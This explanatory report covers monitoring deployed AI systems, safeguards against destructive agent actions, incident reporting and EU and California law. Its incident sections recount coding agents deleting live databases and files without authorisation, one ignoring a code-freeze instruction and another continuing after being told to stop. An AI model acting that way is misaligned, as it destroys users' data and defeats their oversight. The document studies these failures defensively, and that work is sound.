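Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a small museum opened. If all ten answers are 1931, the entropy of the answers is 0. If four are 1931, three are 1927 and three are 1934, it is about 1.09. A model that is inventing a date will often give a different one each time, so high entropy is a warning that the date may be invented.

The method cannot detect an error that the model makes consistently. If a maintenance assistant's document store contains a superseded repair procedure, the assistant may describe that procedure in all ten answers, which gives an entropy of 0. It may also consistently repeat a widespread misconception that the model learned in training. Conversely, ten good suggestions for a birthday present may all differ, which gives high entropy without any error. Generating ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

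More recent work tries to detect fabrication within a single answer as the model writes it. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies a version of CUSUM that learns from examples which tokens are suspicious. This detector raised an alarm 11 to 13 tokens after the fabrication began, compared with 31 for a simpler detector with the same rate of false alarms. That is still well above the theoretical minimum, which is about 1.3 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. The delays cover only the fabrications that the detector caught. An 11-token delay is long enough for the name of an invented court case to appear on the screen.

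### When most alarms are false

A detector can have impressive accuracy and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million outputs include 100 harmful ones, of which it flags 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless outputs, or 9,999. The share of correct alarms is

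95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

If the service produces a million outputs a day and a reviewer needs two minutes for each alarm, checking every alarm takes about 336 hours a day, or 42 people on eight-hour shifts. For half of the alarms to be right, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 1 in 10,500 harmless outputs.

Counting the alarms without reading them does not solve the problem. If harmful outputs double to 200 a day, daily alarms rise from about 10,094 to 10,188. The daily count varies randomly with a standard deviation of about 100, so the doubling would not stand out on any single day. CUSUM would need a week or two to detect it, even if nothing else changed.

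Running a second detector on the flagged outputs can reduce false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 90 harmful outputs and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so nearly half of the remaining alarms are right. Any mistakes that the two detectors share would reduce the benefit. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, reports that developers increasingly combine safeguards in this way and warns that monitoring methods have substantial limitations.

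The number of false alarms a company can tolerate depends on what happens after each one. Airbnb set its safety detector to catch as many cases as possible, accepting more false alarms, because a flagged conversation goes to a person. The same setting would be intolerable if each alarm closed a customer's account. Most of the sensitive categories that Airbnb tracks occur in well under 0.1% of turns, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of how often the assistant fails to involve a person when it should in those cases are very uncertain.

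### Privacy

The records most useful for finding a failure are often the most private. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends that developers log the content of tool calls and their results, which for a medical assistant could include a patient's diagnosis. It also recommends redacting these logs and restricting access to them, so that monitoring does not expose private data. Airbnb removes identifying details, restricts access to its logs and excludes users who opt out. Such protections can make failures harder to find. Privacy rules slowed Anthropic's search for three bugs in 2025, and people who opt out may meet failures that others do not.

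Removing names may not be enough to protect users' privacy. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that outsiders could identify an agent's user from timestamps and details of the agent's activities. They also note that some monitoring tools, such as Anthropic's Clio, report only patterns across many conversations. This protects individuals but hides rare events. If a tool showed only patterns shared by at least 1,000 conversations, the 100 harmful outputs in a million would never appear.

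Strong privacy protection can also rule out central monitoring. The developers of Wellness Buddy, a mental health chatbot for Kenyan students, proposed storing conversations on the user's own device, where only the user could read them. The developer would then learn about a dangerous answer only if the user reported it. As a compromise, the device could run the checks and send back only counts of failures by version. This would tell the developer that something had gone wrong but not what the chatbot wrote.

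### How often monitoring is missing

Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure provides steady service, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules, and its large-scale effects. Participants reported that trusted standards were lacking, logs were scattered across many machines, costs were high, and incentives to share information about incidents were weak. The study collects experts' views and does not measure how many companies monitor their systems.

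There is direct evidence on monitoring for one sensitive use, mental health support. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 chatbot interventions from 11 countries. Only two of the studies reported a formal process for monitoring adverse events, and none defined the term. Most reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

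Both studies with formal monitoring found problems. The Woebot trial recorded four cases of undesired behaviour, including a message that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm. In the Therabot trial, clinicians supervised every response and had to correct the chatbot 13 times, for example when it gave inappropriate medical advice. The lack of reporting in the other studies is not evidence of safety. Some of them may have monitored without reporting it, and the review mostly covers early research projects, so commercial services may do better or worse.

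Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that clinicians could read every message in a large service. They suggest using classifiers to select conversations for people to review. This is more practical here than in the earlier example because the danger is more common. If 2% of conversations involve a risk of self-harm, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. It would still miss 1 in 20 of the conversations that involve a risk.

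## Limiting damage when an agent acts wrongly

Monitoring finds most faults over hours or days, but an agent can destroy a company's records in seconds. The damage depends on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo its actions. Access and recovery were both problems in an April 2026 accident at the software company PocketOS, which the company's founder and its cloud provider have each described.

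### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its live database with the cloud provider Railway on a volume, which is storage that works like a disk. Its programming agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day, before anyone had recovered the data.

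By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's test environment when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. This required an API token, which serves as a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, without realising that it could also delete volumes. The volume held the live database, and Railway's software deleted it in nine seconds after a single request from the agent, without asking for confirmation.

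Writing for Railway, engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab confirms in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent found a token on the user's machine, that the token gave access to the whole account, and that the deletion ran immediately. Why the agent did it is less certain. When Crane asked, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. Crane calls this a confession, but a model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is weak evidence of what caused the action.

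Crane also wrote that Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. He quoted Railway's documentation as saying that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could find was three months old, and PocketOS restored it. Crane spent Saturday helping customers rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Meanwhile, drivers were arriving to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their reservations.

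PocketOS appears to have recovered all its data. Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site, and Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said the restoration took 30 minutes from when he and Crane were in touch. Abdelwahab says the customer has "all their data", while Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) says "apparently in full". According to Abdelwahab, the request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable, so it is unclear whether they were ever destroyed. Crane did not know that a recent copy existed, so having one did not shorten the disruption to his customers that weekend.

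Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything, and an old part of Railway's API that lacked the delay Railway applied to deletions elsewhere. Railway added the delay there and promised to show more clearly what each token allows. Crane also blamed Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destructive commands in its documentation. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

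### Two similar deletions

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. Nolan (2025) reports that the user had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. That instruction was meant for exactly this situation, unlike the general rules about caution that the agent at PocketOS broke.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, retells a developer's Reddit post about how Claude Opus 5 wiped his website's live database in July 2026. The agent had direct access to the database and ran a command that compares two versions of a database's structure. The command needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool empties before use, and the agent mistakenly gave it the address of the live one. The tool emptied all 22 tables and rebuilt the structure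 from outdated files, so two tables disappeared. Backups and other sources restored only part of the content. The site was a personal project, so the harm was small.

Each agent chose a wrong action, and each could reach live data with no safeguard to stop it. Some critics said PocketOS had given its agent too much access. ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, quotes Crane as replying, "Didn't give it access, it found it". That is a fair description, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because an agent that can read a computer's files has whatever access the passwords in those files give.

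### Why a written instruction enforces nothing

System prompts are, as Crane puts it, "advisory, not enforcing", because they are part of the text from which a model calculates its next token. An instruction not to delete data makes a delete command less likely, perhaps far less, but the model can still produce one, and the harness may then run it. The provider's server enforces permissions outside the model. It checks what the agent's access token allows and refuses anything else, whatever the agent has read or written.

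Instructions also leave gaps. The rule that the PocketOS agent quoted afterwards prohibits destructive *git* commands, which change a project's version history, unless the user asks for them. It does not cover deleting a storage volume. A careful employee would see that the same caution applies, but a model might not, and nobody can list every destructive command in every tool.

Explicit prohibitions are still worth writing, because one from the user stopped the attacks when Anthropic reran one of its cybersecurity incidents. But they don't always work, as the Replit case shows.

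Software that enforces a rule can also fail. Crane cites a Cursor employee who admitted in December 2025 that there was a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep an agent from changing anything until the user approves. Developers should therefore test that software, for example by trying to delete a disposable volume with the agent's own token and confirming that the server refuses.

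### Where the chain could have been cut

The earliest safeguard is to give the agent narrow permissions. Pan and colleagues recommend defining an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like that of an untrusted service account. Crane claimed that every Railway token is in effect unlimited. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, including one for a single project and environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the live database. It would not have protected the test volume, because it restricts where the holder can act but not what the holder can do there. A token that could only change domains would have protected both.

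When one agent delegates to another, each should receive only the permissions its own part of the task requires. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents exceeded their authority more often as tasks passed down longer chains of delegation, even when they completed more of the work.

Keeping test and live systems apart would also have helped, but they are separate only if nothing in the test environment can write to the live system. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case, taken from a since-deleted Reddit post, in which a developer told Claude Code to work only on copies of his files. The test folder contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led to the live ones. When the agent cleared the test folder, the deletion followed the links and removed 48,218 live files. The simplest way to prevent this is to run the test environment on another machine or under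 an account that has no access to live data.

If an agent needs to change live data, a check outside the model can examine each action before it runs. The check might allow reading, allow changes that are easy to reverse, and hold everything else. It must be based on an action's effect, because the action's name can be misleading. The command that emptied the website's database was called "migrate diff", which sounds like a comparison. The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a check would have had to look up what was stored there. A check in the harness that watches for file deletions could miss a request sent over the web, so the best place for the check is the provider's server, which every request has to pass through.

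A tool's maker can also remove the dangerous operation. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) announces that version 8 of Prisma, the tool used on the website, has no reset command and no shadow database. Madden works for Prisma, so this is partly advertising, but the principle is sound because an agent cannot pass the wrong address to a feature that has been removed.

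A delay before deletion lets the owner reverse a mistake. In an earlier description of Railway's method by Abdelwahab, the software marks a volume with a deletion time instead of erasing it immediately, and the owner receives a link that can restore it for 48 hours. Crane noticed the loss almost at once and contacted Railway within ten minutes, so this method would have let him restore the volume with little disruption. The delay would not help with a loss that nobody notices for a month, such as one wrongly deleted customer record among thousands. It also does not cover records that an agent overwrites or payments it sends, unless those systems have their own delay.

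Built-in undo features have similar gaps. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that Claude Code's undo function, according to its documentation, covers changes made with the agent's own editing tools but not files the agent deletes, moves or copies through shell commands. Such commands caused the largest losses described here.

The last safeguard is an independent backup, which should be stored elsewhere and which the agent's credentials should not allow it to delete. The developer who lost 48,218 files had a version history, but it was on the same computer, and the agent destroyed the stored contents along with the files. The software could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files' contents.

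### When one action defeats several safeguards

Suppose an agent attempts a wrong destructive action once in 1,000 tasks, a check misses 5% of these attempts, and the backup fails 2% of the time. If the three are independent, the chance of an unrecoverable loss is

0.001 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.000001,

or one in a million tasks. If the same action also destroys the backup, the last factor becomes 1 and the figure rises to 50 in a million. For a company whose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, that is the difference between one loss in almost three years and one every 20 days.

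Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause defeats safeguards that look separate. It matters even when it is only occasional. Let p be the chance of a wrong action, m the share that the check misses, b the chance that the backup fails by itself, and c the share of wrong actions that also destroy the backup. Then

P(loss) = p × m × [c + (1 − c) × b].

If one wrong action in ten also reaches the backup, there are 5.9 losses per million tasks. Halving the backup's own failure rate to 1% would lower that only to about 5.5, while moving the backup out of the agent's reach would lower it to 1.

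The check can also fail for the same reason as the agent. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that agents built on the same model tend to fail together. If a second copy of the model reviews the first one's actions, and both mistake a live volume for a test volume, the check may miss far more than 5% of the wrong actions. The table uses an assumed miss rate of 50%.

| Situation | Unrecoverable losses per million tasks |
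|---|---|
| All three independent | 1 |
| Action also destroys the backup in 10% of cases | 5.9 |
| Check misses half of the wrong actions | 10 |
| Action always destroys the backup | 50 |
| Check misses half and action always destroys the backup | 500 |

These rates are invented, and a real company would struggle to measure them, because one in a million is far too low for ordinary testing to establish. It can more easily find out whether its safeguards could fail from the same cause, by listing what the agent's credentials can reach and checking whether the backups are included.

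### Stopping, handing over and shutting down

The credential mismatch was a natural point for the PocketOS agent to stop and report the problem. Pan and colleagues suggest that an agent's operating procedure should say when the agent should stop or ask for help, and which actions need a person's confirmation.

Whether to ask depends on what a mistake would cost. If asking takes $5 of somebody's time and the person would catch the mistake, asking is worthwhile whenever

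probability of a mistake × cost of the mistake > $5.

If an action could destroy records worth $50,000, the agent should ask before acting unless the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 10,000. If a backup reduces the potential loss to $500, the agent should ask only when the chance is above 1 in 100. Reversible actions therefore need fewer interruptions. Tests of agents' confidence have found that their own estimates of this chance are unreliable, so it is safer to use the type of action to decide when an agent must ask.

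When an agent stops, something or someone else has to do its work. The fallback may be an earlier version, a fixed program that handles only standard cases, a read-only mode, or a person. PocketOS's customers fell back on payment records and calendars, which was slow but kept them in business. A company should test its fallback before it has to rely on it.

A fallback model for risky work should have less authority, because a weaker model is not automatically safer. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes how developer Sebastien Guillemot asked Claude Fable for a script to clean up temporary files. While the model was reviewing the script, Anthropic's harness flagged the work as risky and switched to Claude Opus 5, then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 went ahead with a test of the script's safeguards, and Guillemot lost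 700 GB of data, including a week's work. The switch may have contributed to the loss, though Tom's Hardware does not claim that it did. After the switch, the replacement model could still delete the user's files.

A reliable off switch for an agent ends the program, cancels its queued jobs and revokes its credentials, so that nothing it has already started can continue. Telling the agent to stop is not enough, because the model processes that message as one more piece of text. TechRadar reports that in February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email after a successful trial on a small test inbox. The agent began to delete and archive hundreds of messages and continued after she told it to stop.

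Even a switch that always works may be too slow if a person has to press it. Claude Code deleted the 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. An automatic limit acts faster. The cleanup deleted about 55,550 files in total, including about 7,300 it was meant to delete, so a limit of 10,000 deletions would have stopped it after about 20 seconds and saved at least 38,000 live files. The same limit would not have helped at PocketOS, where a single request deleted everything.

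### How much human approval adds

Crane wants destructive operations to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete itself, such as one by text message or email. Typing "DELETE" into a box is not enough, because an agent can do that as easily as a person can. An agent with access to the inbox can also approve its own request by email.

A person who sees the request may still approve it wrongly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people did a simulated flight task with a computer aid that was usually right. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and sometimes followed its advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

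Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering too many approval requests. The closest well-studied equivalent is in hospitals, where software warns doctors about risky prescriptions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of the alerts were irrelevant, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit makes it easy to dismiss an important alert too. The review didn't involve AI agents, so it gives good reason to expect the same problem with them but doesn't show how often people approve an agent's mistakes.

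A company can control how many approval requests a person receives. Suppose an agent runs 50 commands per task, and one task in 1,000 includes a wrong destructive command. A person who has to approve every command sees one bad request in 50,000. At ten seconds each, that is about 139 hours of approvals for every mistake, and few people would still be reading the requests by then. If only irreversible commands need approval, and these occur in one task in 20, the person sees one bad request in 50. Spending two minutes on each of those 50 requests would take 100 minutes.

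A request for approval also has to contain facts that do not come from the agent. If the PocketOS agent had asked for permission to delete a test volume, a busy programmer might well have agreed, because the request would have repeated the agent's mistake. The programmer would have been much less likely to approve the deletion if Railway had stated in the request that the volume belonged to the live service.

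### What the safeguards cost

The delay that would have protected PocketOS frustrates people who really want to delete something. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a thread on Railway's support forum, the user meirelon mistook the 48-hour wait for a fault and kept repeating the command. In another thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a user asked staff to erase a volume immediately and begged them not to touch the live one in the same project. Railway replied automatically that nobody could shorten the wait. If a token or a hurried employee could cancel the delay, it would protect much less. Clearer status messages would remove most of the confusion.

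Safeguards also make software more complicated, which people resist. Before Guillemot lost his files, Fable had proposed extra code to avoid deleting files that other agents were still using, and he told it the result was far too complicated. Nobody knows whether that code would have prevented the loss.

Supervision can use up the time that an agent saves. In a Rubrik survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders, reported by ACS, roughly 86% said that agents needed more manual oversight than they saved in efficiency. Rubrik is a security company that sells protection against such problems, and the survey recorded opinions rather than hours, so the figure is probably better evidence of frustration than of lost productivity.

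Safeguards differ greatly in how much they slow an agent down. Approval interrupts the work every time, and a strict check sometimes blocks a legitimate action. A narrow token takes a few minutes to set up and then causes no delay until the agent needs something outside it. An independent backup needs storage and an occasional test that it can be restored, but it doesn't slow the agent. With the rates assumed earlier and records worth $50,000, putting the backup out of the agent's reach cuts the expected loss from $2.50 a task to 5 cents. A company that can make only one improvement should usually start with an independent backup.

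## Incident reporting, correction and legal duties

If an AI agent deletes a company's records, restoring a backup recovers them but doesn't make the agent less likely to delete them again. To prevent repeat failures, engineers in older industries use a routine called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system), which Pan and colleagues apply to AI. Staff report each failure, classify it, find the cause, correct it, retest the system, and compare failure rates before and after the correction. The law now requires only a few companies to follow parts of this routine, mostly after severe harm.

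### From one failure to a correction

Engineers can do some of the analysis before anything goes wrong. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways a system could fail, with the likely causes, warning signs and controls for each. The table shows Pan and colleagues' row for unsafe actions. The last column applies it to the agent that was told to delete duplicate customer records and deleted one of two customers called Maria Garcia.

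| | General entry | Duplicate-record agent |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | Ambiguous operating procedure, excess permissions, mistaken target, no rollback | Instructions define a duplicate as a matching name, and the agent can delete records permanently |
| Warning signs | Action outside the task's scope, access to credentials, attempted destructive call | The agent tries to delete one of two records with different birth dates |
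| Controls | Least privilege, independent check on actions, confirmation, rollback | The agent can only mark records, a separate program compares birth dates, staff confirm deletions, and the database keeps deleted records for 90 days |

Many engineers also score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores to set priorities. The product can mislead because a catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a moderate nuisance scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The most severe failures therefore need attention even when their total score is low.

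When Maria Garcia complains that her account has vanished, the incident report should record the harm, the agent's actions, and the versions of the model, prompt and tools. Pan and colleagues look for causes at four levels: a technical component, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the wider network and its governance. Here the agent skipped a check (the loop) and deleted a record without authority (conduct). A better definition of a duplicate would prevent this mistake, but removing the agent's permission to delete would also stop it from deleting customers for other reasons.

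Pan and colleagues count retraining, a revised policy or a stricter check on actions as a repair, and each repair creates a new version that needs testing. The tester should repeat the original task several times and then run broader tests, because a repair can expose another fault, as Anthropic's rounding fix did. For systems that modify themselves, Pan and colleagues would count every retained change as a repair and have it tested independently, because a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit the evaluator.

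### Checking whether the correction worked

Suppose the agent wrongly deleted 12 records in 40,000 tasks before the repair and 5 in 40,000 afterwards. The rate has fallen by 58%, but the numbers are small. If failures are rare and independent, a rough 95% interval for the new rate divided by the old one is

(r₂/r₁) × e^(±1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the old and new rates, and a and b are the numbers of failures. The interval runs from 0.15 to 1.18, so the true change could be anything from an 85% fall to an 18% rise. With ten times as many tasks and failures, it would narrow to a fall of between 42% and 70%.

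To avoid waiting for 170 wrong deletions, a company can also count the attempts that a check blocked, which should be more common than completed deletions if the check works. Pan and colleagues recommend measuring the proportion of unsafe actions that a system intercepts before they have any outside effect. A drop in attempts per task suggests that the agent itself has improved, whereas a better check alone could reduce completed deletions.

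Timing can also make a repair look better than it is. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad month, and if the month was bad partly by chance, the next one will probably be better even if the repair did nothing. Using a longer period before the repair as the baseline gives a fairer comparison.

### Why a count is not a rate

The example used 40,000 tasks in both periods, but a successful product's use grows. If the agent went from 12 wrong deletions in 40,000 tasks to 20 in 200,000, the count would rise by two-thirds while the rate fell from 3 to 1 per 10,000 tasks. A manager who saw only the deletion counts would conclude that the agent had got worse.

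Field records of AI agents that include exposure are hard to find, so Pan and colleagues demonstrate the method on driverless cars, an older, non-generative technology whose records include mileage. Companies testing these cars in California report disengagements, in which a car leaves autonomous mode. The data cover 479 disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019. The intervals in the table are calculated from Pan and colleagues' standard errors.

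| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove about 2.7 million miles and Zoox's fewer than 100,000.

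Waymo also seemed to be improving, with an estimated fall of 2.1% a month, or about 40% over two years. The Poisson distribution, the simplest model of such counts, assumes that events occur independently, which makes the variance of a count equal to its average. Under that assumption, Waymo's trend was nearly two standard errors below zero, which is weak evidence of progress. But its monthly counts had about twice the variance expected under the Poisson model. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by √2.03, or about 1.4, which left the trend only 1.3 standard errors below zero. They conclude that the honest course was to keep monitoring rather than report progress. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement after the same correction.

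Even a clear fall in disengagements would not prove that the cars had become safer. Disengagement counts do not measure crashes, and they omit dangerous driving when nobody takes over. Changes in the routes or the fleet could also alter the rate.

The same correction will probably matter for generative AI, because one bad update can cause hundreds of failures one week and none the next. For agents, Pan and colleagues suggest replacing mileage with task-hours or tool calls.

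### What public incident databases can show

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect accounts of AI failures, largely from news reports. Pan and colleagues consider a newer registry of agent incidents useful for finding cases but not for estimating failure rates. Still, a single well-documented case can show that a failure is possible. A developer who reads how an agent followed links out of a test folder and deleted live files can add that failure to a failure-mode table and build a test for it.

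Trends in the number of reports are much harder to interpret, because

reported incidents = exposure × failure rate × share of failures reported.

Suppose use triples, the failure rate halves, and growing press interest doubles the share of failures that are reported. An incident database would then receive 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3 times as many reports, even though each use is half as likely to fail.

The share of failures that gets reported also differs by company and by kind of failure. The PocketOS deletion is known because the company's founder wrote about it, and other deletions are known only from Reddit posts. A wrong answer that nobody notices never reaches a database. A company that publishes detailed postmortems may also look worse than one that publishes nothing. Readers therefore can't use these databases to rank companies by safety. Pan and colleagues call for reporting standards that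 would pair each account with the system's exposure, which only the companies running the systems can supply.

### European duties

The European Union's AI Act places most of its duties about system failures on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include those used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as safety components of certain regulated products.

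The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those from people or other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible means. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives the example of a hospital whose new X-ray machine changes the format of the images its AI receives. Article 15 sets no maximum failure rate, so a lot depends on technical standards, which are late.

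*Article 72*, in the European Commission's edition, requires providers to "actively and systematically" collect data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. Waiting for complaints would not meet that duty. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires a provider to report a serious incident to the national authority, investigate it, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must tell the authority before any investigation that would alter the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A provider that rolls back a failing model should therefore keep the old version, its settings and its logs.

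Under the EU AI Act, a malfunction must be reported only if it is a serious incident. Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance* says the Commission's draft guidance counts wrong classifications, large drops in accuracy and downtime as possible malfunctions. Under the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, a malfunction is a serious incident if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists these harms as death, serious damage to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. OlarteMoure also includes incidents that "may cause" such harm, which goes further than the Act.

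These duties do not yet bind anyone. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but a week earlier an amending law had postponed the rules that define high-risk systems. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for most such systems and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the law's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Commission explained in slides, included in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply, so nobody is subject to the related duties. The slides described the proposal, but the reasoning also fits the final law.

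Systems already on the market when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers of generative AI will need to know whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, already have a separate duty. They must track, document and report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

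### California's duty

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reports. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

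- tampering with a model's weights, or gaining access to them or stealing them, when this results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

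The last kind need not cause actual harm, but it excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Members of the public can also submit reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Each year from January 2027, the office will publish only anonymised, combined information, so outside engineers will learn little about the cause of any one incident.

| Duty | Who reports | Deadline | Practical effect |
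|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | From December 2027 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Since August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |

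### Ordinary failures outside these laws

Most of the failures that companies and users have described in detail would not trigger any of these duties. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, and a programming agent is not normally a high-risk system. Anthropic's serving bugs and the accidental deletion of a customer record would not trigger them either, unless serious harm followed.

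The 2026 cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems also seem to fall outside California's definition. They caused no known deaths or injuries, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the incidents it voluntarily disclosed.

It would be harder to say whether OpenAI had to report a repeat of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. Under the European duty on general-purpose models, OpenAI might have to report deaths or serious harm to health if it found a causal link to the update. In California, the duty to report could depend on whether the update amounted to "loss of control", which the law does not define.

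### Liability for a chatbot's mistake

A company can owe compensation for a failure even if it had no duty to report it. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death, and it told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

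Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for information from its chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave no evidence of how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used generative AI, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. A company that answers customers' questions about its own rules should expect them to rely on the answers.

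Later American rulings show how much the setting matters. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court ruled in May 2025 that OpenAI was not liable for defamation after ChatGPT invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could make mistakes, and the journalist who received the claim did not believe it. The same month, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue claims that a chatbot app was a defective product that had contributed to her son's death. The judge did not decide whether the app was defective.

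Lawsuits create an incentive to prevent failures but are a poor way to learn about them. Few people would sue over a few hundred dollars, and a settlement may keep the details secret.

### Should companies have to report harmless failures?

The best argument for reporting near misses is that luck often determines how much harm a failure does. An agent that wrongly deletes a database has made the same mistake whether or not there is a good backup. If one wrong deletion in 50 causes a permanent loss, a law that covers only permanent losses would not require reports of the other 49. Many companies also use the same few models and tools, so reporting a near miss at one can prevent an accident at another. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system that reveals harmful patterns as the first aim of incident reporting, and near-miss reports would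 serve that aim well.

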